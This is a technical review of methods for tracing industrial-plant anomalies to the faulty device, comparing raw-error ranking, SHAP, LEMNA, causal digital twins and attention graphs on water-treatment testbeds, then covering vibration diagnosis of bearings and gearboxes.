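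In the test data, 67 manipulations of single devices come from 47 real attacks on SWaT and its sister plant WADI. The other 89 come from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process.

The researchers tried raw-error ranking and eight attribution methods, but not ALE. The eight were SHAP, LIME, LEMNA, gradient saliency, three refinements of gradient saliency (including integrated gradients), and a counterfactual method that replaces one channel's readings with their normal average, or the reverse.

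They narrowed these down with an artificial test. They took a window of normal data, treated the network's own forecast as the true outcome, and shifted one channel in the window by two standard deviations, so that the shift was the only source of error. Gradient saliency, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, ranking by raw error placed the shifted channel four to six times further down the list than these three did.

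But this test puts raw errors at a disadvantage because the false values are in the window but not in the reading that the detector compares with its forecast. When a sensor starts to misread, its false value appears in that reading first.

To compare methods across plants of different sizes, Fung and colleagues introduce a measure called AvgRank. If the manipulated device is in position $r_a$ on the list for anomaly $a$, in a plant with $N_a$ channels, then over $A$ anomalies

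$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{r_a}{N_a}$$

A lower AvgRank is better, and a random order would score about 0.5. An AvgRank of 0.187 corresponds to about tenth place among SWaT's 51 channels, or 23rd among WADI's 123.

When the researchers ranked the devices by raw error at the moment of detection, they obtained these results:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right device first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
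|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the best detector, the top-ranked device was the wrong one in about three out of five detected cases. That figure excludes anomalies the detector missed. Of all 156 manipulations, the CNN ranked the right device first in only 40 (26%).

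The results look slightly worse than they are because Fung and colleagues score each manipulated device separately. When an attacker manipulates two devices at once, at most one of them can rank first. Franco de la Peña and colleagues scored ShaTS more leniently, counting it as a success if the method found any one of the manipulated devices.

The best detector depends on how a crew uses the list. The CNN ranked the right device first most often, which matters to a crew with time for only one inspection. The GRU had the lowest AvgRank, so a crew working down the list would, on average, reach the right device sooner. According to Fung and colleagues, that crew would still have to check more than 14% of the devices. The GRU also detected the fewest manipulations, and those may have been easier to trace.

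AR and PASAD did worst, although they can't spread errors from one channel to another. Fung and colleagues attribute the poor results to these detectors not modeling the relationships between devices. When a pump responds normally to a false level reading, they detect only the change in the pump. This is a warning against applying Van den Kerkhof and colleagues' advice to a plant with control loops, but it isn't a direct test of that advice. AR compares each reading with the ten before it, so a constant false value can soon look normal, whereas Van den Kerkhof and colleagues compare each reading with its long-term average.

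At the moment of detection, the more elaborate methods (gradient saliency, SHAP and LEMNA) had a worse AvgRank than raw errors with all three neural networks. For the CNN, they scored 0.257, 0.224 and 0.246, compared with 0.187 for raw errors.

### Too early or too late

These poor results are mainly due to timing. The three attribution methods analyze a window of 50 readings, normally the last 50 before the alarm. If the alarm sounds ten seconds after an attack begins, only 10 of the 50 readings are from the attack, and the rest are from normal operation. If it sounds several minutes later, the window contains other devices' reactions as well as the original manipulation.

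Fung and colleagues divided the detected manipulations by how long the alarm took. For the CNN, the AvgRank was as follows:

| Method | Alarm within 50 seconds (52 cases) | After 50–99 seconds (10 cases) | After 100 seconds or more (41 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 |
| LEMNA | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 |

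Every method did worst on early alarms, which made up about half of the CNN's detections. LEMNA scored 0.388, not much better than a random order. Raw errors also did poorly, which is surprising because a sudden false reading should immediately produce a large error on its own channel. One possible explanation is that some of these alarms came from the previous attack. Attacks on SWaT often followed each other closely, so the anomaly score may already have been high when the next one began.

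Late alarms reduced accuracy less consistently. SHAP and gradient saliency became less accurate after 100 seconds, as expected if side effects had filled the window, but LEMNA and raw-error ranking did not. The middle group also has only ten cases, and each group contains different attacks, some of which may be easier to trace than others.

For a fairer comparison, Fung and colleagues analysed the same detected anomalies again with a window that begins exactly when the anomaly does. They also tried this window on anomalies that the detector had missed. The figures are again for the CNN:

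| Method | Detected, window before the alarm | Detected, window from the start of the anomaly | Missed, window from the start of the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

LEMNA improved from 0.246 to 0.112, which on SWaT would move the manipulated device from about 13th place to about 6th. Its gains with the other two networks were similar. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window starts with the anomaly. Their results clearly support this for LEMNA, but SHAP and gradient saliency only roughly matched raw errors on all three networks.

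On a poster published by CAE Community (2024), the same researchers write that gradient saliency, SHAP and LEMNA "perform well", depending on the properties of the attack. But the researchers could choose the ideal time window only because they had a log of the attacks. An operator reading the list when the alarm sounds would not have that benefit, because nobody knows at that point when the anomaly began.

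Much of the improvement may be possible without knowing the exact start. When Fung and colleagues left out the alarms from the first 50 seconds and kept the ordinary window, LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.101. That figure covers different cases from the 0.112, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that windows full of normal data hurt LEMNA's rankings more than side effects do.

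Raw errors were much less accurate for missed anomalies than for detected ones, as one would expect, because an anomaly escapes detection when its errors are small. LEMNA, SHAP and gradient saliency did about as well on both. An engineer could therefore run these three methods when no alarm has sounded but an operator suspects a problem for some other reason, such as poor water quality.

### Sensors, valves and pumps

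Accuracy also depends on what kind of device is at fault. For all 156 manipulations, with the window starting at the anomaly, the CNN's AvgRank was as follows:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

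A continuous actuator, such as a valve that can be 40% open, can take any position. Raw errors are worse at tracing an anomaly to an actuator than to a sensor, perhaps because moving a valve causes large errors in the flows and levels around it. Attribution methods measure which inputs influenced the forecast, and Fung and colleagues suggest this may let them connect a sensor's error to the actuator that caused it.

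Attribution methods do badly on actuators that only switch between states. In a plant the size of SWaT, LEMNA's score of 0.291 would put the responsible valve or pump in about 15th place. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat a state as if it were a continuous quantity. Gradient saliency, for example, estimates what would happen if an input changed slightly, but a valve recorded as 0 or 1 can only jump from one value to the other. ShaTS, which switches all of a valve's codes together, also had trouble with valves.

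The difference between the two kinds of actuator may be partly due to the plants they come from. SWaT records valves and pumps as states, while the continuous actuators probably come mostly from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Each simulated manipulation affected only one device, which may have made the simulated cases easier regardless of actuator type.

Small or gradual deviations are harder to trace than large, sudden ones, whichever method engineers use.

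Faults in several devices at once are also harder to trace, as they were with contribution plots. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.070 when one device was manipulated and 0.252 when several were. Some increase is unavoidable because only one device can rank first, but that would explain only a small part of the gap.

### Combining the methods

Because raw errors work better soon after an anomaly begins and attribution methods work better later, Fung and colleagues combine them. They put the raw error, gradient saliency and LEMNA scores on a common scale and add them up, giving the two attribution methods extra weight if the device is an actuator:

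$$s = \begin{cases} s_{\text{error}} + s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{for a sensor} \\ s_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}}) & \text{for an actuator} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that somebody has tampered with valve MV-101, and that the level sensor LIT-101 is reacting to it. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 2.5:

| Device | Raw error | Saliency | LEMNA | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
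|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT-101 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MV-101 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The plain sum ranks the sensor first, but weighting the sum moves the valve above it. If the sensor had been at fault, the same weighting would have put a healthy valve first. The ensemble therefore relies on a judgement that ranking by raw error places actuators too low.

Fung and colleagues tested the ensemble with the CNN on all three plants, with the window either before the alarm or at the start of the anomaly. The best value of $\beta$ was between 1.5 and 3.25 in all six combinations. The ensemble had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most of the moments they checked in the first 150 seconds. This held even when they counted those seconds from the alarm, so the gain doesn't depend on knowing when the anomaly began.

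The best results came with $\beta$ at 2.5 and attributions calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues chose these settings on the same anomalies they used to measure the result, so the improvement might be smaller at a new plant. The values of $\beta$ were similar across three plants, which makes it less likely that the gain came from chance in the tuning. Still, practitioners in the earlier survey gave only middling ratings to lists with roughly the same error rates as the ensemble's.

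### Why earlier studies reported better results

Fung and colleagues found two earlier studies that checked attributions against the device an attacker had manipulated. Both reported high accuracy, but on very few attacks.

Kravchik and Shabtai listed the devices that their CNN flagged in ten attacks on SWaT. By Fung and colleagues' count, the lists identified the correct location in eight of the ten. Each list contained one to four devices, so this result is closer to the top-5 column in the table of raw-error results than to the share of cases in which the right device came first. The top-5 figures for the three neural networks are 55% to 63%. Luck could explain much of the difference, because if the true rate were 60%, a random sample of ten attacks would still give eight or more correct results about one time in six. Kravchik and Shabtai also chose the attacks that they assigned to the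 plant's first stage, so the ten were not a random sample.

In one of the two failures, an attack kept pump P-101 running. The list contained four devices, including the backup pump P-102, but not P-101. ShaTS confused the same two pumps.

In *E-SFD*, Hwang and Lee (2021) applied SHAP to an LSTM detector on a different dataset to show operators which sensors were behaving abnormally. Checking many sensors after every false alarm is impractical. According to Fung and colleagues, Hwang and Lee evaluated two attacks and found that the three channels with the highest errors were enough to identify the manipulated one. A method that succeeds only 60% of the time would still get both attacks right in more than a third of such tests.

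### After the alarm

These results suggest that the control system should update its list after the alarm. It could show the raw-error ranking at once, since that was the most accurate single method at that point, and replace it with the ensemble's ranking 25 to 50 seconds later. An operator who has 20 minutes before a tank overflows can easily wait that long, but an operator in an alarm flood may have to start with the less accurate list.

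Fung and colleagues also recommend calculating attributions after the event from the plant's data historian, the database that stores its past readings. An engineer can find the first unusual change in the record, start the window there, and then try several other starting points. If the same device stays near the top each time, the result depends less on a guess about when the trouble began. This method suits the maintenance crew better than the control-room operator, who has to act before anyone has time to study the record.

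Wear has no clear starting point to choose, and a 50-second window covers only a tiny part of a change that takes weeks. All 156 manipulations had a definite start, so they can't show how well this approach works for slow faults.

Engineers can't recover the order of events from stored data if the plant never recorded it, so Kravchik and Shabtai suggest adding data from the plant's network. An engineer who knows that the level sensor controls the pump, and not the other way round, can also rule out some possible causes.

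## Using the plant's structure to find the cause

SHAP and similar methods show which inputs changed the detector's score, but not which device caused the anomaly. Birihanu and Lendák (2025), in *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems*, write that such explanations cover "the model's causal effects, not the domain's causal effects". But they still use SHAP to look for root causes in SWaT, the Singapore water plant.

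An engineer can look up in the control program that the controller opens the inlet valve because the level reading is low. Normal data from the plant show only that a low reading and an open valve occur together. Researchers have tried several ways to add this kind of causal knowledge to an attribution, or to extract it from the data.

### Replacing a reading with what the other devices imply

SHAP usually fills in a missing reading with values from normal operation, whatever the other devices are doing. Mishra and colleagues use the values that the other devices imply. For each device $j$ in a window of 50 readings, they proceed as follows:

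1. Set device $j$ aside and compress the rest of the window into about ten numbers. They use either a variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of autoencoder that compresses data into a probability distribution, or UMAP, which keeps similar windows close together.
2. Find the three normal windows whose compressed numbers are most similar.
3. Copy device $j$'s record from each of these into the alarm window, and run the detector again.
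4. Average the drop in the anomaly score.

With $K = 3$ normal windows $W'$, the score is

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{W'} \bigl[f(W) - f(W_{-j}, W'_j)\bigr]$$

where $W_{-j}$ is the alarm window without device $j$ and $W'_j$ is that device's record from a normal window.

In the earlier example of three gauges reading 3, 0 and 0, the two healthy gauges imply that the first should read 0, and substituting that value removes the whole error. The faulty gauge therefore ranks first, with the same scores as in reconstruction-based contributions. If there are only two gauges and they disagree, they still get equal scores.

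Mishra and colleagues prove that conditioning changes a device's score by at most $L \cdot W_1$ compared with using random normal windows. Here $L$ is the steepest rate at which the detector's score can change with the device's record, and $W_1$ is the distance between the two distributions of replacement values. If a device's readings are unrelated to those of the other devices, conditioning makes no difference.

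This method can work poorly when the faulty sensor is part of a control loop. If a level sensor falsely reads low, the controller opens the valve and stops the pump. In most normal windows with an open valve and a stopped pump, the level really is low, so the replacement value is also low. Substituting it hardly reduces the anomaly score, and the method attributes little of the anomaly to the false reading.

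Averaged over the attacks in SWaT, the VAE version put 53.7% of the attacked devices in the top three, and the UMAP version put 48.1% there. ShaTS reached 39.3% and Kernel SHAP 5.5%. A random order of 51 devices would score 5.9%, so Kernel SHAP did no better than chance in this test.

The average covers attacks with very different results. The VAE version found every attacked device in 17 of the 36 attacks, only some of the attacked devices in 5, and none in 14. The UMAP version also found none in 14 attacks, though not the same 14. The ranking can also change during an attack. In attack 36, the VAE version ranked an attacked device in its top three for much of the time, but its top three for the attack as a whole included no attacked device.

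Window length also affected the VAE version's score, which was 59.2% with windows of 5 readings and 28.7% with windows of 500. One explanation took about 22 seconds, fast enough for an operator who has 20 minutes to act.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They added six kinds of artificial fault to the recorded data, including slow drift and complete loss of signal, and report that the method consistently found the altered sensors. Process engineers judged that the method identified the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. The paper gives no success rate for either test. The furnace's controllers also can't respond to faults added to recorded data, so the artificial faults lack the side effects that make real ones hard to trace.

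### Scoring pairs of devices

Avdalović and colleagues look for combinations of devices with their factorisation machine, which gives weights to pairs of devices as well as to single ones. They calculate its scores for each of the 50 seconds after the alarm and average them. The results on SWaT, with single and pair weights counting equally, were as follows (a lower AvgRank is better):

| Method | Right device first, all attacks | AvgRank, all attacks | Right device first, attacks on several devices | AvgRank, attacks on several devices |
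|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 6.8% | 0.341 | 25% | 0.154 |
| SHAP | 6.3% | 0.291 | 10% | 0.189 |
| LEMNA | 6.2% | 0.302 | 10% | 0.201 |
| LIME | 0.0% | 0.359 | 0% | 0.171 |

The factorisation machine did best on attacks on several devices, which it was designed for, but SHAP had a better average rank over all attacks. The results include only attacks that the detector caught, which were 34 of 41 overall and 8 of the 13 on several devices. All the success rates for attacks on several devices are multiples of 5%, which would fit a total of 20 manipulated devices. In that case, the factorisation machine identified five devices and SHAP identified two. Avdalović and colleagues didn't compare their method with raw-error ranking, which beat SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of detection in Fung and colleagues' tests.

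In the main example, an attacker manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT-402 and AIT-502. The high pair weight between them confirmed that they belonged together, but it did not reveal a sensor that an operator would otherwise have missed, because both already stood out on their single weights.

A pair weight is the same in both directions, so a high weight for a level sensor and a pump shows the operator that their relationship is abnormal, but not whether a false sensor reading made the pump run incorrectly or the pump drained the tank.

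### Following a graph of the plant

Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, start with the plant's layout. They link two devices if the process or the control logic connects them, and give each link an energy, which is low when the two readings fit together and high when they conflict. The total energy of the plant's state is

$$E(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{linked}} \phi_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \sum_i \phi_i(x_i)$$

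The second sum measures how unusual each reading is on its own. A sensor's score is the slope $|\partial E / \partial x_i|$. For a pump that is either on or off, the score is the difference in energy between the two states. Further steps estimate each device's influence across many possible states of the plant. For the highest-ranked devices, they also estimate how strongly that influence depends on the devices' neighbours.

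Suppose three gauges are all linked to each other, and each link has an energy equal to the squared difference between its two gauges' readings. If gauge 1 is faulty and the readings are 3, 0 and 0, the scores are 12, 6 and 6, so gauge 1 ranks first. If the engineer leaves out the link between gauges 1 and 3, the scores become 6, 6 and 0, and gauge 1 ties with gauge 2, which is healthy. The ranking therefore depends on how accurately the engineer has drawn the links.

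The links in the graph have no direction. Evangelatos and colleagues say that it isn't causal, and that the direction of each link has to be worked out from the control logic and the order of events.

They report that the top-ranked device was almost never right when they used few of SWaT's variables, and always right when they used many. This is odd, because more variables mean more devices to choose from. One possible reason is that the small selections left out the attacked device. By their measure, though, the ranking as a whole gets worse as they add variables. They don't say how many attacks they scored.

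The energy method was compared only with GNNExplainer, which finds the part of a graph that a neural network needs to keep its prediction. Because GNNExplainer explains a network rather than a plant, beating it is weak evidence that the energy method would beat SHAP or raw-error ranking.

### A separate model for each device

A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside the plant. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) build one from a graph with arrows. They get the graph in three steps:

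1. For each device, they select up to ten other signals whose recent values carry information about it.
2. They run the PC algorithm, which deletes the link between two signals if they become independent once other signals are held fixed.
3. They add rules, such as that causes come before effects, that flow affects level, and that a controller's output drives the valve or pump.

For SWaT, this took 23 minutes and produced 127 links. Each device then gets its own small equation, which predicts its value from its direct causes alone. Its score is the prediction error divided by the usual size of that error:

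$$s_i = \frac{|x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } i]|}{\sigma_i}$$

This should handle side effects better than a network that predicts everything together. Say a tank is 80% full, somebody changes the reading to 40%, and the controller opens the valve, as it should below 50%. The valve's direct cause is the reading, and an open valve is normal at a reading of 40%, so the valve's score is close to zero. The level reading should have been about 80%, so if its usual error is 2 percentage points, it scores 20.

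The advantage may not last long. Homaei and colleagues use the past five seconds of data, so if the false reading stays at 40%, the sensor's past values will soon be 40% as well. The only remaining clue is then that water is flowing in while the level stands still. But a tank that takes an hour to fill rises by about 0.14% of its height in five seconds, far less than the usual error.

Each model includes what drives its device, so the twin avoids the main weakness of the AR and PASAD detectors, which flagged healthy pumps for responding normally. Homaei and colleagues report that an earlier SWaT system, by Koutroulis, Mutlu and Kern (2022), combined single-device models with hand-drawn causal links and raised no false alarms, but depended heavily on expert knowledge.

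Homaei and colleagues rank the suspected devices by combining the device scores into one index and calculating how much it changes when each device goes from its normal to its abnormal value. The index gives more weight to devices with many causes and effects in the graph, which biases the ranking toward well-connected healthy devices over faulty ones with few connections.

In reported tests on SWaT, its sister plant WADI, and HAI (a partly simulated control testbed), the top-ranked device was the cause in 78.4% of cases, and the top three included the cause in 91.3%. The corresponding figures for SHAP were 45.2% and 68.7%.

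Part of the evidence for the graph is circular. Homaei and colleagues found that 90.8% of the SWaT links they could check agreed with known physical relationships, but they had used physical rules to build the graph. In a better test, on artificial systems with known links, the method found 87% of the links on average. These systems were simpler, and the one modelled on SWaT had 45 links.

### One attack at 94.3%

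Homaei and colleagues also report 94.3% accuracy in tracing a single SWaT attack, number 15, which they describe as a coordinated attack that spread from the second stage to the fifth. Koistinen and colleagues exclude attack 15 from their analysis because it had no physical effect on the plant. Mishra and colleagues' tables omit it too, along with the four other attacks that Koistinen and colleagues exclude.

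Accounts of attack 1 also conflict. Homaei and colleagues say that the attacker manipulated the level sensor LIT-101, and that their method correctly ranked it first, ahead of valve MV-101. According to Koistinen and colleagues, the attacker opened MV-101, and Mishra and colleagues' tables also list MV-101 as the correct answer. If those two accounts are correct, the causal twin ranked the wrong device first in the example used to showcase it. The papers may number the attacks differently, but each description would still have to match an attack in the log, and Homaei and colleagues have not published their code or data.

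Mishra and colleagues' method found none of the attacked devices in 14 of 36 attacks. Their table looks less impressive than a single figure of 94.3%, but it is much more useful to an engineer because it shows which valves and sensors the method tends to miss.

### Attention weights as arrows

Koistinen and colleagues use a neural network with attention, in which each device's prediction draws on the recent behaviour of the others. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much device $j$ contributes to the prediction for device $i$:

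$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}\,T} + S_{ij}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from each device's recent readings, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on a few devices. $S_{ij}$ measures how similarly the two devices behave and can include a map of the plant. The softmax function makes each device's weights add up to 1. The network keeps the six largest, and the software draws the strongest as arrows to and from the suspect devices.

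The list of suspects is the three devices with the largest raw errors. The arrows are there to help an engineer understand how the trouble spread.

The detector raised alarms for 20 attacks on SWaT. For 15 of them, an attacked device was among the three highest-ranked devices for at least one alarm. That is 75% of the attacks with alarms, but only 42% of the 36 attacks with a physical effect. Long attacks set off several alarms, each with its own top three, so an operator might have had to check more than three devices.

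Koistinen and colleagues judged the arrows correct or partly correct for 12 of the 20. They made this judgement themselves from plant documents, knowing what the attacker had done. "Partly correct" includes arrows that connect the right devices in the wrong direction, a mistake that sends a crew to the wrong device.

In one case, an attacker switched on pump P-102. The three top-ranked devices were a flow meter in the sixth stage and two valves in the third. Koistinen and colleagues rated the causality as correct because arrows led from the flow meter to the pump and the valves. An operator who didn't already know about the pump would have had little reason to pick it out.

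### Why the success rates aren't comparable

The headline results depend on what each team counted:

| Method | Origin of the links | Attacks counted | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution (VAE) | None | 36 on SWaT | Share of attacked devices in the top three | 53.7% |
| Factorisation machine | None | 34 detected on SWaT | Attacked device first | 6.8% |
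| Energy graph | Plant layout and control logic | Not stated | Top device is an attacked one | Near 0% to 100%, depending on the number of variables |
| Causal digital twin | Data plus physical rules | Detected attacks on SWaT, WADI and HAI | Cause ranked first | 78.4% |
| Attention network | Data plus a simple plant map | 20 with alarms on SWaT | Any attacked device in the top three of any alarm | 75% |

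Several teams have tested SHAP, so it can serve as a rough yardstick. Mishra and colleagues found that its top three candidates contained 5.5% of the attacked devices. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found that they contained at least one attacked device in 8 of 21 attacks, or 38%. Homaei and colleagues report 68.7%. The definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain a twelvefold gap between the lowest and highest figures. The detector, the background data and the time window must matter a great deal, so a new method's score means little unless it is compared with other scores in the same paper.

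Results for individual attacks are easier to compare. These seven show how differently two of the methods can behave:

| Attack | Attacked device | Conditional attribution (VAE), top three | Attention network, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve MV-101 | Found | No alarm |
| 4 | Valve MV-504 | Missed | No alarm |
| 7 | Level sensor LIT-301 | Found | No alarm |
| 8 | Pressure sensor DPIT-301 | Found | Found |
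| 17 | Valve MV-303 | Missed | Found |
| 19 | Chemical sensor AIT-504 | Missed | Found |
| 28 | Pump P-302 | Found | Missed |

The attention network and conditional attribution each found devices that the other missed. But the attention network's three successes in the table came late. Two of the alarms sounded in the last few minutes of the attack, and the third sounded 19 seconds after it ended.

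### Correlation and the plant's drawings

A common objection to attention weights and learned graphs is that they may reflect only correlation. Two pumps that both start when a tank is full will look closely related, even if neither affects the other. Koistinen and colleagues found that, without a map of the plant, their network often drew arrows between pumps or valves that behaved alike but were far apart and had no causal connection.

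The PC algorithm handles this case better. At any given tank level, knowing one pump's state doesn't help predict the other's, so the algorithm deletes the link between them. But this works only if the plant records the common cause. Homaei and colleagues give the example of flow and pressure, whose relationship changes between normal operation, cleaning and backwash, when water flows backwards to flush the filters. If no channel records the operating mode, the algorithm may keep a false link. They advise having an expert check the graph.

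Methods that learn causes from data did poorly in Mishra and colleagues' comparison. Two of them, RCD and CIRCA, put no attacked device in the top three, perhaps because they come from research on faults in online software and suit a water plant badly. AERCA, which learns which devices' past readings help to predict others, reached 29%. These results are far below the 91.3% that Homaei and colleagues report for their own causal method.

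Piping diagrams and control programs can supply the causal direction that the data lack. If the program switches a pump according to a level reading, the arrow runs from the sensor to the pump, regardless of how the two are correlated. When Koistinen and colleagues added a simple map linking the devices within each stage and linking neighbouring stages, the meaningless arrows disappeared.

The map can also remove real connections. An attack on the pressure sensor DPIT-301 in the third stage disturbs the backwash pumps in the sixth, and the network found this connection with only a weak map. Koistinen and colleagues warn that a stronger map could suppress such long-range links.

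Drawings also go out of date. Homaei and colleagues assume that the plant's causal structure stays the same, but SWaT's behaviour changed within two years. A detector that Koistinen and colleagues trained on 2015 data raised three or four false alarms an hour on 2017 data. When somebody replaces a pump, an engineer can correct the drawing, but a learned graph needs new data.

No one has yet measured how much the drawings help. Homaei and colleagues tested their method with some components removed, but did not compare links learned from data with links taken from the plant's documents. A fair test would run the same detector on the same attacks with each set of links and count how often it ranked the attacked device first.

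Even a perfect drawing of the plant can't identify the first cause in a loop, because the level reading controls the valve and the valve changes the level. But an operator can use the drawing to check whether the valve's position matches the reading. If the tank reads full and the valve is still open, the valve has not followed the control program, and the crew should inspect the valve and its command signal. If the tank reads low and the valve is open, the valve is responding correctly to the reading, and the crew should next measure the water level by hand.

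## Rotating machinery

The parts that fail in a motor, fan or gearbox usually have no data channel of their own, unlike the valves and pumps of a water plant. An accelerometer measures vibration from the shaft, bearings and gears together, so a maintainer can't tell from the sensor's name which part to repair.

The possible faults require different work. Brito, Susto and colleagues (2021), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe how each one usually changes the vibration. In the table, 1× is the frequency at which the shaft turns, 2× is twice that frequency, and so on:

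| Fault | What is wrong | Where the vibration grows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | The shaft is heavier on one side | 1× | Add or remove weight |
| Misalignment | Two coupled shafts are out of line | 2× and 3× | Realign the shafts |
| Looseness | A mounting or joint has play | 2× and 3×, sometimes other multiples and fractions | Tighten or refit |
| Bearing damage | A ball or its track has a crack or pit | The bearing's fault frequencies | Replace the bearing |
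| Gear damage | A tooth has worn, cracked or broken off | Around the rate at which the teeth mesh | Replace the gear |

### From vibration to features

An accelerometer takes thousands of readings a second. Each record in one of Brito and colleagues' datasets has 20,480 readings and lasts about one second. Engineers condense such a record into a few features, often starting with the root mean square (RMS) and the kurtosis. For $T$ readings with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

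$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (x_t - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis can separate a steady hum from occasional knocks, which RMS can't do. For example, two invented signals each have 100 readings, half positive and half negative. Every reading in the first has a size of 1.73, while the second has 98 readings of size 1 and two of size 10. Both signals have an RMS of 1.73, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first and 22.6 for the second. However, a knock can come from a pitted bearing, a chipped gear tooth or a loose bolt, so neither measure identifies the faulty part.

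The frequency spectrum is more specific because it shows how much of the vibration occurs at each frequency. A feature can be the energy in one narrow band. If a shaft turns 30 times a second, imbalance raises the energy in the band at 30 Hz, and misalignment raises it in the bands at 60 and 90 Hz.

The spectrum can also show which shaft is at fault. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a gearbox whose drive shaft turns 30 times a second and whose driven shaft turns 7.683 times. The gears mesh 630 times a second, so a peak at 630 Hz could come from either gear. But a damaged tooth meshes once per turn of its gear, so it produces side peaks spaced 30 Hz apart if it is on the drive gear and 7.7 Hz apart if it is on the driven gear.

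### The fault frequencies of a bearing

A rolling bearing has balls or rollers between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which normally stays still. The balls run on a track in each ring, called a race. If the outer race has a crack, every ball strikes it in passing. The rates at which balls pass a point on the outer and inner races are

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

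Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ is the number of turns per second, and $d$ is the diameter of a ball. The pitch diameter $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle $\varphi$ is the angle at which the load passes through the balls.

With nine balls, 30 turns a second, a ratio $d/D$ of 0.2 and a contact angle of zero, the results are $135 \times 0.8 = 108$ Hz for the outer race and $135 \times 1.2 = 162$ Hz for the inner race. The balls travel round the bearing more slowly than the shaft, at 12 turns a second, so nine balls pass a fixed point $9 \times 12 = 108$ times. The inner ring overtakes them by 18 turns a second, which gives $9 \times 18 = 162$. A damaged ball has its own frequency, the rate at which it spins:

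$$f_{\text{ball}} = \frac{D f_r}{2d}\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)^2\right) = 72 \text{ Hz}$$

The example is close to a real bearing. For the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset, a common benchmark, Chen and colleagues list fault frequencies of 107.55 Hz for the outer race and 162.45 Hz for the inner race at 30 turns a second. They also write that the bearing has 12 rolling elements. But the two frequencies always add up to $n f_r$, the number of rolling elements times the rotation rate, and here they add up to 270 Hz, so the bearing has nine. If a plant's records listed 12 balls with the same proportions, the software would look for an outer-race fault at 144 Hz instead of 108 Hz. It would miss the peak, because measured frequencies normally differ from the formula by no more than 2% (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023, *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*).

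The peak may also be hard to see in the ordinary spectrum, because each impact makes the machine ring at a frequency far above 108 Hz. In the CWRU recordings of outer-race damage, the ringing is at about 2,900 and 3,400 Hz. Engineers therefore use envelope analysis, which traces the outline of the ringing and takes the spectrum of that outline. The impact rate then appears as a peak.

### SHAP on eleven detectors

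Brito and colleagues wanted to diagnose faults without labelled examples. They trained ten unsupervised detectors, plus an ensemble of all ten, and used SHAP to rank the features behind each alarm. They then removed RMS and kurtosis, which show that a fault exists but not its type or location, and took the highest-ranked remaining feature as the diagnosis.

The first dataset comes from a bearing that ran at 2,000 turns a minute until its outer race failed. It has 984 records, and the researchers labelled the last 453 as faulty. The detectors received five features: RMS, kurtosis and the energy at the outer-race, inner-race and ball frequencies. The second comes from a two-stage gearbox whose pinion (the smaller gear of a pair) was either healthy or had one of eight kinds or degrees of damage. For the gearbox, the diagnosis was the damaged stage.

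The table shows six of the eleven detectors. The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms, and 100 is perfect:

| Detector | F1, bearing | Outer race named | F1, gearbox | Right stage named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 97.2 | 99.6% | 99.7 | 86.1% |
| HBOS (histograms) | 98.4 | 99.4% | 99.5 | 86.8% |
| MCD (distance from the centre of the data) | 99.5 | 82.2% | 99.8 | 58.1% |
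| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 39.5% | 99.8 | 96.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | 60.8 | 7.7% | 89.7 | 69.2% |
| CBLOF (distance from clusters) | 60.9 | 5.0% | 99.1 | 93.4% |

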